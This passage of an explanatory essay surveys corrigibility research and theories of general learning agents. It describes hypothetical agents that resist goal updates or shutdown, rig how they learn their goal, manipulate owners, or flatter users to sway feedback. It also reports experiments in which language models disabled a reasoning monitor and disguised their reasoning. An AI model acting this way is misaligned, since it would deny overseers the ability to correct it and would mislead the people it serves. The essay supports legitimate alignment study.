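| obeys updates | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| ignores updates | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

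The added reward always raises the total to what the robot would have expected without an update. This compensates the robot for the disaster, so it writes the software that ignores updates to save 0.01 points. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the saving and however large the disaster. Armstrong likewise warns that an indifferent agent may dismantle its off button for the materials, and says designers must combine indifference with more active measures.

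Rewards that compensate an agent for being shut down can also give it a reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad news. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses its off button on tails. The reward for a press equals the score the agent expects when nobody presses the button. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so that reward is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm and expects 10 whichever way the coin lands.

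Armstrong's version avoids this mistake. The update signal passes through a random gate that has a tiny chance of blocking it, and the reward that compensates the agent for switching goals is calculated by comparing worlds that are identical up to that point. If the coin landed tails, it did so in both worlds, so the arm gains nothing. However, the agent then acts as if the gate will always block the signal. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, show that such an agent will bet on its favoured outcome at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't affect its score. They also note that a compensating reward for switching goals is unstable, since the agent would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting it from its own code.

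### The Corrigibility Transformation

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* treats the agent's goal as part of the state, along with the rest of the environment. A goal update is then an event that the agent can predict and might try to prevent. In three steps, Hudson's method turns a goal that gives the agent a reason to prevent updates into one that doesn't.

1. Give the agent a free and reliable way to refuse updates. Every action now has two versions, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them. Jamming the receiver has a cost, so the agent has no reason to do it when it can refuse for free.
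2. For each action, predict the long-run score by the original goal if the agent refuses updates and continues to pursue that goal.
3. Reward the agent with this predicted score for either version of the action, and add a small bonus δ for the version that accepts.

The new reward for action a in state s is

R(s, a) = Q(s, a while refusing) + δ if the agent accepts updates,

where Q is the prediction from the second step. The agent receives the reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out, and its discount factor is 0, so it cares about nothing later. It still acts with foresight because the predictions look ahead. With δ = 0.5, the robot's options are as follows.

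| Action | Value by the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| serve and refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| serve and accept updates | 4 | 10.5 |
| jam the receiver, then serve and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| jam the receiver, then serve and accept | 9 | 9.5 |

The original goal favours refusing, and the new one favours serving drinks while accepting updates.

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible in the sense that the same actions would be best even if the goal were guaranteed to survive every update sent through an official channel. Until someone requests an update, the agent also achieves the original goal as well as an agent that still had it, and no other corrigible goal does better.

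The proof covers goals that place no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. It assumes that an action has the same consequences under either goal, which would be false if people treated the agent differently because of its goal. Hudson expects that in practice people would cooperate more with a corrigible agent. Interfering with the official channel must also have some downside for the agent, which is otherwise indifferent to blocking it.

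However, the agent has no reason to maintain the channel. If the receiver broke, repairing it would take time away from serving drinks and would not raise the predicted score. If the robot needed the receiver's socket for a kettle, it would unplug the receiver. Hudson acknowledges that an agent might block updates as a side effect of something else. An extension of the method penalises building agents that aren't corrigible, but designers have to know which actions would create such agents.

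The experiments compared the transformation with simpler approaches. In one, a simulated agent had to cross two tiles that could trigger a shutdown. It was supposed to accept a shutdown from one tile, the official channel, and disable the other. With both tiles active, it accepted an official shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the 90% chance that the tile sent a signal. Agents trained in four other ways did so in fewer than 10% of runs.

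In the second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision could trigger an update. Agents that could not refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit, so removing the option to refuse had encouraged them to stop the update from being sent. When fruit was plentiful, they picked about five unsupervised unripe fruits per test but only 0.3 supervised ones.

Hudson also tested three language models on programming problems they could solve only by cheating. The models could switch off a monitor that read their reasoning. They did so 73% of the time when their goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, and 1% of the time when the prompt described the transformed goal. But that prompt explicitly told them not to disable the monitor, so the result mostly shows that the models followed an instruction. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from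 17% to 0.1%, though only the original prompt had told them to avoid getting caught.

None of this guarantees that a network trained with the new reward will acquire the new goal. If it acquires the original goal instead, it will also be able to refuse updates.

### Learning a goal from people

Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that a correction gives it useful information. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a 2017 result of this kind, the Off-Switch Game. Suppose a robot is about to make strong coffee for a party, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the coffee is worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of 2. If the owner knows which is true and can switch the robot off, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot should leave the switch alone. If the owner lacks some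 of the robot's information, the robot may have a reason to ignore the switch.

This protection fails if the designers make a mistake in the rule for learning the goal. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction. Its programmers assume they can correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The agent instead investigates which drugs satisfy people most, and resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

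An agent may also manipulate what it learns. Suppose a household robot starts with even odds that its job is cooking or washing. There are two pizzas, each worth 0.5 if the job is cooking, and one mud stain, worth 0.5 if the job is washing. Each move subtracts 0.05 from the robot's reward. The robot can reach two levers in the house that determine which job counts.

| Plan | Expected score |
|---|---|
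| cook and wash, without touching the levers | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.6 |
| cook, then pull the lever for cooking | 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8 |

The robot pulls the lever and ignores the mud, so it becomes certain of its goal without learning anything about what its owner wanted. Armstrong points out that an agent could also manipulate people into giving the answer it prefers, by asking leading questions, waiting until they are tired, or bribing them.

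Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if the agent's expectation of it is the same under every policy. Whether cooking counts toward a robot's goal is riggable if the probability is 50% when the robot leaves a set of levers alone and 100% when it pulls the right one. If the robot instead asks its owner and is equally likely to hear either answer, the average probability stays at 50%.

Even so, the robot may have a reason to avoid asking. In a variation on an example from Armstrong, one of the two jobs is easy and the other is hard, and the robot will find out which is which before it starts. Doing the right job earns 3 points if it is the easy one and 1 point if it is the hard one. Without asking, the robot can do the easy job and expect 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points. If it knows that its owner would answer "whichever is harder", it would get only 1 point by asking, so it doesn't ask. Each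 job would still have a 50% chance of being the right one, but asking would ensure that the right one was the hard one.

A robot cannot influence the learning process if its goal depends on something already settled, such as a note its owner sealed that morning. Avoiding the note would not help, because the robot's score depends on the note's contents whether or not the robot reads them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe one way to get this property. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands to adults and later serves alcohol to anyone wearing one. If it earns rewards for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband, because this earns about 0.99 per guest, compared with 0.50 for judging ages as well as it can. The designers can instead reward it for serving guests who would have had a wristband if it had checked everyone's identification. Whether a guest qualifies then depends only on age, so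 handing out extra wristbands no longer helps.

However, the actual wristband then no longer determines the reward, so people can't use it to control the robot. A note sealed in the morning has a similar drawback, since it can't record a change of mind in the afternoon. If the goal is instead whatever the owner wants in the afternoon, the robot may be able to influence what the owner wants.

### When people's own goals change

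Carroll and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant that always accepts the latest instruction would place the order, even though she had tried to bind her later self in advance, as Odysseus did.

In the Dynamic Reward MDPs of Carroll and colleagues, a person's state of mind determines how they score each outcome, and the system's actions can change that state of mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose which scoring rule the system should serve, and find a problem with each.

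| Which preferences count | A case with a poor result |
|---|---|
| those the person has at each moment | the system makes Bob a conspiracy theorist |
| those the person has at the end | it does the same to Bob, even when it has only one step |
| those the person has at the start | it pushes Derek into a career he will hate |
| those the person would have had without the system | it pushes Derek into the same career |
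| those of the moment, with no influence on them allowed | it does nothing in most of the examples |
| those of the moment, looking one step ahead | it shows a user clickbait |
| one set that the designer considers correct | it pushes Derek into the same career if the designer chooses his ambition |
| all attainable ones, which must each prefer the system's actions to inaction | it does nothing for Bob |

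Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He won't pursue poetry unless his assistant encourages him, and once he is a poet, he dislikes it. An assistant that follows his original preferences should keep encouraging him anyway. Under the same standard, if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, and later stops believing them by chance, the system will try to draw him back.

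Changing how far ahead a recommender system plans doesn't solve the problem. A system that plans only one step ahead shows clickbait because users enjoy it at first, though they later lose trust in the recommendations. A system that plans further ahead accounts for this loss, but it also has time to benefit from changing what users want.

The last standard in the table guarantees that no version of the person is worse off than if the system did nothing. It also rules out most useful help when those versions disagree. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. They are cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of legitimate influence.

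Making a system corrigible doesn't solve this problem either. Hudson's method preserves the actions that the original goal favoured, so if a system served whatever preferences Bob had at the moment, its transformed version would still expose him to conspiracy theories. It would stop if he asked, but after the exposure he would no longer want to ask.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how their models should respond to correction. In its constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models not to undermine legitimate human oversight, for example by deceiving their developers or trying to escape retraining. The models may still object openly and decline to take part in work they consider wrong. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to serve what people value, within limits the company sets and subject to human oversight.

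These documents express the developers' intentions in ordinary language and do not define a reward function with proven properties.

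## What fixed goals mean for claims about general learning agents

Researchers use "general" to describe learning agents that are competent at many tasks, that keep learning for as long as they run, or that form and revise their own goals. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a robot could learn a thousand household jobs in a factory and then stop learning, while another could only serve drinks but keep adjusting to the household's tastes for as long as it runs. Neither robot needs to be able to question or revise its own goals.

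The best-known theories of general agents keep the final goal fixed. How much this matters depends on which abilities a theory is meant to describe.

### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes a theoretical agent called AIXI that can learn to act in any computable environment. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent chooses actions to maximize its expected total reward over its lifetime.

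If the agent knew its environment μ, meaning the probability of every observation and reward after every history, it could in principle compare all policies and pick the best. AIXI doesn't know μ, so it plans with a weighted mixture of all the computable possibilities,

ξ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) μ,

where K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Suppose a household that always wants tea takes 10 bits to describe, and one that alternates between tea and coffee takes 13. AIXI starts out giving the first household eight times the weight of the second. If it serves tea twice and earns a reward only the first time, it can rule out the household that always wants tea.

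No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can compute K for every environment. Hutter describes a computable version that outperforms any other agent whose program is at most l bits long and runs within time t. This version's computation time is on the order of t × 2^l, which is about 10³⁰ times t even for 100-bit programs.

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, use the same weights to score any agent. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and measure it by

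Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, Υ(π) is its intelligence, and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. The sum runs over E, the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. This limit keeps the total reward finite without a discount factor.

The table compares two agents in three environments, with invented complexities that are far smaller than real ones would be.

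| Environment | K(μ) | Weight | V for a chess program | V for a simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rewards tea | 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| rewards tea at first, then coffee | 5 | 0.031 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| rewards winning at chess | 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 |

The chess program scores 0.017 and the simple learner 0.138. Legg and Hutter likewise conclude that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would have a very low Υ. AIXI has the highest possible Υ.

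Like AIXI, the measure relies on K, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent machines but possibly a lot for simple ones.

A household that changes its mind is another environment in the sum, like the one in the second row. Each extra bit needed to describe the changes halves the environment's weight, so an agent that coped badly with complicated changes of mind could still have a high Υ.

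### How a goal can be both fixed and flexible

Legg and Hutter chose to give an agent its goal through a reward signal, much as people train an animal with treats. The alternatives they considered were building the goal in, which would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words, which would require an agent that understands language. The agent always tries to maximise its reward, so in one sense its goal is fixed. But the reward can come from winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else, so in a broader sense the goal is flexible.

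Both descriptions are correct because they apply to different rules. "Maximise the reward signal" is a rule for the agent, and nothing that happens can change it. The rule that produces the signal belongs to the environment and can depend on the date and on everything the agent has done. A household may want tea in May and coffee in June, or it may come to want sweeter tea because the robot kept adding sugar. AIXI could learn to handle both kinds of change.

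But AIXI could not conclude that it should stop maximising reward. If its owner argued that it should care about the guests' health instead, AIXI would treat the argument only as evidence about which drinks will earn rewards. If it could earn more reward by changing the owner's mind, it would have a reason to do so, like the system that exposed Bob to conspiracy theories.

Legg and Hutter point out that an agent in complete control of its rewards could give itself the maximum reward. They think the most accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent, but for simplicity they make the goal system part of the environment. Hutter explains that people will eventually be the environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". In this framework people, not the agent, can revise what the agent works towards.

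### Whether one reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as ways of maximising reward. This hypothesis is about the abilities an agent would develop while pursuing any one of many possible rewards. Sutton, a co-author, also has a separate reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can express every goal.

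Suppose an agent earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it may have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, or found a company. Legg and Hutter test an agent's breadth by summing its performance over many environments. Silver and colleagues think one environment is enough if it is as varied as the natural world. They also expect such an agent to keep learning, because it can't store in advance everything it might need to know. For example, a person has to learn about polar bears if born in the Arctic, or lions if born in Africa.

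Silver and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, a program that received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go, and the same algorithm learned different skills in chess and shogi. This shows that one simple reward can produce many skills within a game. Silver and colleagues conjecture that the same could hold for a single agent in an environment as varied as the real world, but AlphaZero is much weaker evidence for that. They also don't guarantee how quickly such an agent would learn.

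The pebble collector can revise its subgoals, for example by giving up on beaches and opening a quarry, but it cannot decide that pebbles aren't worth collecting.

*Scalar reward is not enough* replies that intelligent agents have to balance several conflicting objectives. One of its arguments concerns weighted sums. Suppose a household gives the robot two scores from 0 to 10 for each party, one for drinks and one for quiet.

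| Robot's plan | Drinks | Quiet | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rush around | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| stay in the kitchen | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| serve slowly | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the household cares about the lower of the two scores, it wants slow service. But slow service never has the highest weighted sum. With weights that add up to 1, its sum is always 4, and one of the other plans always has a sum of at least 5.

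The best answer to this argument is that a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The designer can give the robot a reward equal to the lower of the two scores when the party ends. No reward function can express some other preferences, such as a limit on expected spills, because they violate the axioms that Bowling and colleagues identified. But these preferences don't refute the 2021 hypothesis, because collecting pebbles could still produce general intelligence even though some other goals have no reward function.

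The reply's argument about changing priorities is stronger. A robot that receives only the combined number can't tell whether a bad party was too noisy or had too few drinks. When the household's priorities change, the robot has to learn again from the new rewards. An agent that receives separate scores for drinks and noise can prepare policies for several trade-offs in advance and switch between them. A defender could answer that an agent with one reward can still track drinks and noise through its observations. *Scalar reward is not enough* accepts that such an agent might construct its own internal rewards, but argues that having designers provide them is more practical. This disagreement is about how to build agents efficiently, and doesn't settle what a single reward could achieve in principle.

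The reply also compares the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI system that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. A reward could be enough for intelligence and still be a terrible thing to maximise. The reply proposes that an agent learn policies for many trade-offs. An overseer, either a person or the agent itself, then reviews the results of the chosen policy and adjusts the trade-off.

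### Learning that never ends

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues criticise three habits of the field. Researchers have a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. They treat learning as a search for a solution, and the agent can stop learning once it finds one. They also assume that reward maximisation can describe every goal. The paper recommends giving up the first two habits and using rewards with more awareness of their limits.

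A theory that describes the environment in detail but lacks a model of the agent can easily represent a household whose tastes change, because the household is part of the environment. It is much harder for the theory to represent a robot that reconsiders its goal while the household stays the same.

The paper's alternative to finding a solution is continual adaptation. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) had already defined this precisely. The definition starts from a basis, which is a set of simple behaviours. For a neural network, each possible setting of the weights could be one element. A learning rule picks an element after each new experience, so learning amounts to switching between elements. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it always behaves like the same element. A continual learner never stops learning, whatever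 happens. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents for it are continual learners.

Suppose the basis contains two behaviours, "always serve tea" and "always serve coffee". At each step, the household's taste has a 0.1% chance of switching from one drink to the other without warning. A robot that settles on tea will be right about half the time in the long run. A robot that changes drinks after every refusal will be right about 99.9% of the time, but it can never settle on one drink.

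Abel and colleagues ran a similar test with ten simulated environments and the same 0.1% chance of switching. They compared two versions of Q-learning over 250 runs. One kept adjusting its estimates by the same proportion, while the other made smaller and smaller adjustments until it effectively stopped learning. The version that kept learning received more reward, a result they call unsurprising.

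Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on which basis is chosen. If the basis includes "change drinks after every refusal" as an element, the same robot has been following that one element all along, so under that basis it has stopped learning. Abel and colleagues expect any definition of this kind to need some reference point, and argue that practical limits, such as the size of a network, usually suggest a sensible one.

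The definition doesn't require an agent to revise its goals. Abel and colleagues assume that a single deterministic reward function captures the agent's whole purpose. The robot in the example keeps changing drinks, but its goal is always to serve the one that the household will accept. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) surveys a wider range of problems and classifies them by what changes and what drives the change. In some of these problems the reward function varies over time, but that doesn't mean the agent reconsiders it. Goals can also change without endless learning. The robot that a technician reprogrammed to clean hotel floors could learn its new job in a week and then stop learning.

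### An evolutionary reply

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, use evolution to explain what adaptation involves. Natural selection makes organisms better at what they already do, but evolution also keeps producing new ways to live. Species move into unoccupied niches and change the surroundings of other species. To last, a species only has to be good enough to survive and reproduce. Hamidi and Deacon argue that a learning agent needs an open-ended search for novelty as well as optimisation, because optimisation works only on problems that someone has already defined.

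Hamidi and Deacon conclude that a single reward can't describe this kind of adaptation. Grass isn't better or worse than grasshoppers, so the outcomes of evolution have no complete ranking. But a species is not an agent with preferences, and an individual grasshopper may still rank all its options. To connect evolution to individual agents, Hamidi and Deacon cite theories in which patterns of brain activity compete and reproduce within one lifetime. These theories remain hypotheses. Survival can also provide a complete ranking, in which all outcomes good enough to survive tie for first and all others tie for last.

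Their argument about individual animals is stronger. An animal that gathers as much food as possible while keeping its expected risk below a limit violates independence, like the household that limited expected spills. But an animal that maximises its chance of surviving the winter has a goal that one reward can express, with 1 for being alive in spring and 0 otherwise. Researchers would have to test which description fits real animals better.

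Hamidi and Deacon also ask where rewards come from. An engineer chooses a robot's reward, so the robot's standards of success are "borrowed". Adding a curiosity bonus gives the robot another goal that an engineer chose. Homeostatic models derive rewards from the body's set points, but the set points come from evolution, and evolution requires organisms that can already maintain and copy themselves.

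Hamidi and Deacon turn to chemistry to end this regress. In their minimal example, one process produces catalysts and another builds a container around them, and each keeps the other going. The combined system can succeed or fail at persisting without anyone having given it that goal. They acknowledge that they haven't shown how anything similar would work in a brain.

A system can have a goal of its own without being able to revise it. The chemical system would keep persistence as its standard whether or not there was any reason to, and in that respect it is no freer than the engineer's robot.

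### Rewards that adapt to the user

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want agents to learn from the consequences of their actions rather than from experts who judge the actions in advance. For example, a user could say whether a cake tasted good, instead of an expert rating the recipe. To keep such an agent useful for many purposes, Silver and Sutton suggest making the reward function a neural network. It might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for someone who wants to get fitter, or return exam results for someone learning Spanish. The user's feedback would then adjust the network over time.

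Suppose a user asks an assistant to help her feel less tired. The reward function at first measures how alert she is at noon, so the assistant recommends more coffee. She sleeps badly and reports being less satisfied. The learning process then shifts weight from alertness to hours of sleep, and the assistant recommends less coffee. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. The agent maximises the current reward function at the lower level, and the system adjusts that function at the upper level to improve the user's feedback.

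Silver and Sutton don't promise perfect alignment, but they expect this design to let people correct a bad reward before it does serious damage. For instance, an agent that makes paperclips could respond to signs of human concern long before it used up the Earth's resources.

In a footnote, they add that human feedback can be seen as a single reward function that forms the agent's overall objective. On that view, the assistant's final goal was always good feedback, and the switch from alertness to sleep only replaced a subgoal. The assistant would also have a reason to influence the feedback, for example by flattering the user. The design makes goals much easier for people to revise, but it doesn't give the agent grounds to question the value of good feedback.

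### What each architecture supports

The architectures differ in what they keep fixed and in who or what can change the rest.

| Architecture | What stays fixed | What can change | Who or what changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | maximising the reward signal | what earns reward | the environment, including people |
| single-reward agent | the reward | skills and subgoals | the agent's learning |
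| OaK | the reward as final standard | subtasks and options | the agent's learning |
| LeCun's design | the list of intrinsic costs | subgoals and cost weights | the configurator |
| homeostatic model | set points and the drive formula | the value of each outcome | the state of the body |
| goal-conditioned agent | the kinds of goal it accepts | the current goal | a user or another program |
| multi-objective agent | the list of rewards | their weights | users or overseers |
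| belief-desire-intention agent | rules for adopting and dropping goals | goals and intentions | requests and new beliefs |
| Gershman's agent | the formula for scoring goals | goals and their rewards | the agent's own choices |
| Silver and Sutton's proposal | getting good feedback | the reward function | the user, through feedback |
| language-model agent | network weights, until someone retrains it | the task and instructions | users, developers and other text it reads |

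These designs give uneven support to the three claims about generality.

| Architecture | Competence across many tasks | Endless learning | Revising its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | yes, in theory | yes, in theory | no |
| single-reward agent | conjectured | expected in a rich environment | subgoals only |
| OaK | intended | intended | subgoals only |
| LeCun's design | intended | possible | subgoals and cost weights |
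| homeostatic model | not its purpose | possible | no |
| goal-conditioned agent | within the range of its training | not required | no |
| multi-objective agent | across trade-offs | not required | no |
| belief-desire-intention agent | depends on its plans | not required | yes, by fixed rules |
| Gershman's agent | untested | while new goals keep appearing | yes, by a fixed formula |
| Silver and Sutton's proposal | intended | intended | only through the user |
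| language-model agent | strong support | limited | tasks, but perhaps nothing deeper |

An agent with a fixed final goal can be broadly competent and keep learning forever. AIXI, for example, has the highest possible Υ although its goal never changes. So the fact that people change their goals is no objection to a theory of competence. But success at many tasks is weak evidence that a theory also describes agents that reconsider their goals.

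It would be unfair to require an agent in which nothing stays fixed, because an agent that revises a goal for a reason needs some standard by which the reason counts. That standard can vary from one revision to the next. Someone who values honesty, kindness and loyalty can notice that loyalty is making them unkind and decide to limit it, and may later decide that kindness has made them dishonest. They can revise each value in light of the others. An agent that maximises a single fixed reward has no second standard by which to criticise it, and this is where it differs most from people revising their goals.

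A reward function that depends on the person's whole history could still fit all these decisions, as one could fit any agent's, but it would not explain why the person found one reason convincing and not another.

Language-model agents don't fit neatly into any of these theories. They first learn from human text and then train on many kinds of reward, such as people's ratings of their answers or the results of software tests. When they work for a user, they usually receive no reward and get their task as text. In 2025, Silver and Sutton listed poetry, physics problems, medical diagnosis and legal summaries among the things a single model could do. This is strong evidence that one agent can be competent at many tasks, but weaker evidence that a single reward in a rich environment is enough to produce such competence, because so much of it came from human text.

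These agents support endless learning only to a limited extent, because the network's weights usually stay the same while people use it. The agent can still adapt through its context and through notes saved for later sessions. Under the definition of continual reinforcement learning, whether this adaptation counts as learning depends on which behaviours the basis contains. If the basis includes the frozen network together with its way of using notes, the agent has stopped learning, but if it contains only behaviours that ignore the notes, the agent may still be learning. An agent can read in its notes that a household has switched to coffee, but notes are a poor substitute for practice when the agent lacks a skill.

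A language-model agent can change its task in response to a reason as well as an order. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight, and the agent learns from an email that she can't manage stairs. It might suggest a slightly more expensive flight from an airport with step-free access. This is goal revision, but the revised goal is probably a subgoal, since the new flight still serves what the user wants.

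It is much less clear whether the model has a final goal behind such choices, or whether it could revise one for good reasons. Misleading context and narrow fine-tuning can both change a model's behavior, but neither is evidence that the model weighed its values and found one mistaken. Anthropic asks its models not to resist retraining, so the company keeps the final decision about their values.
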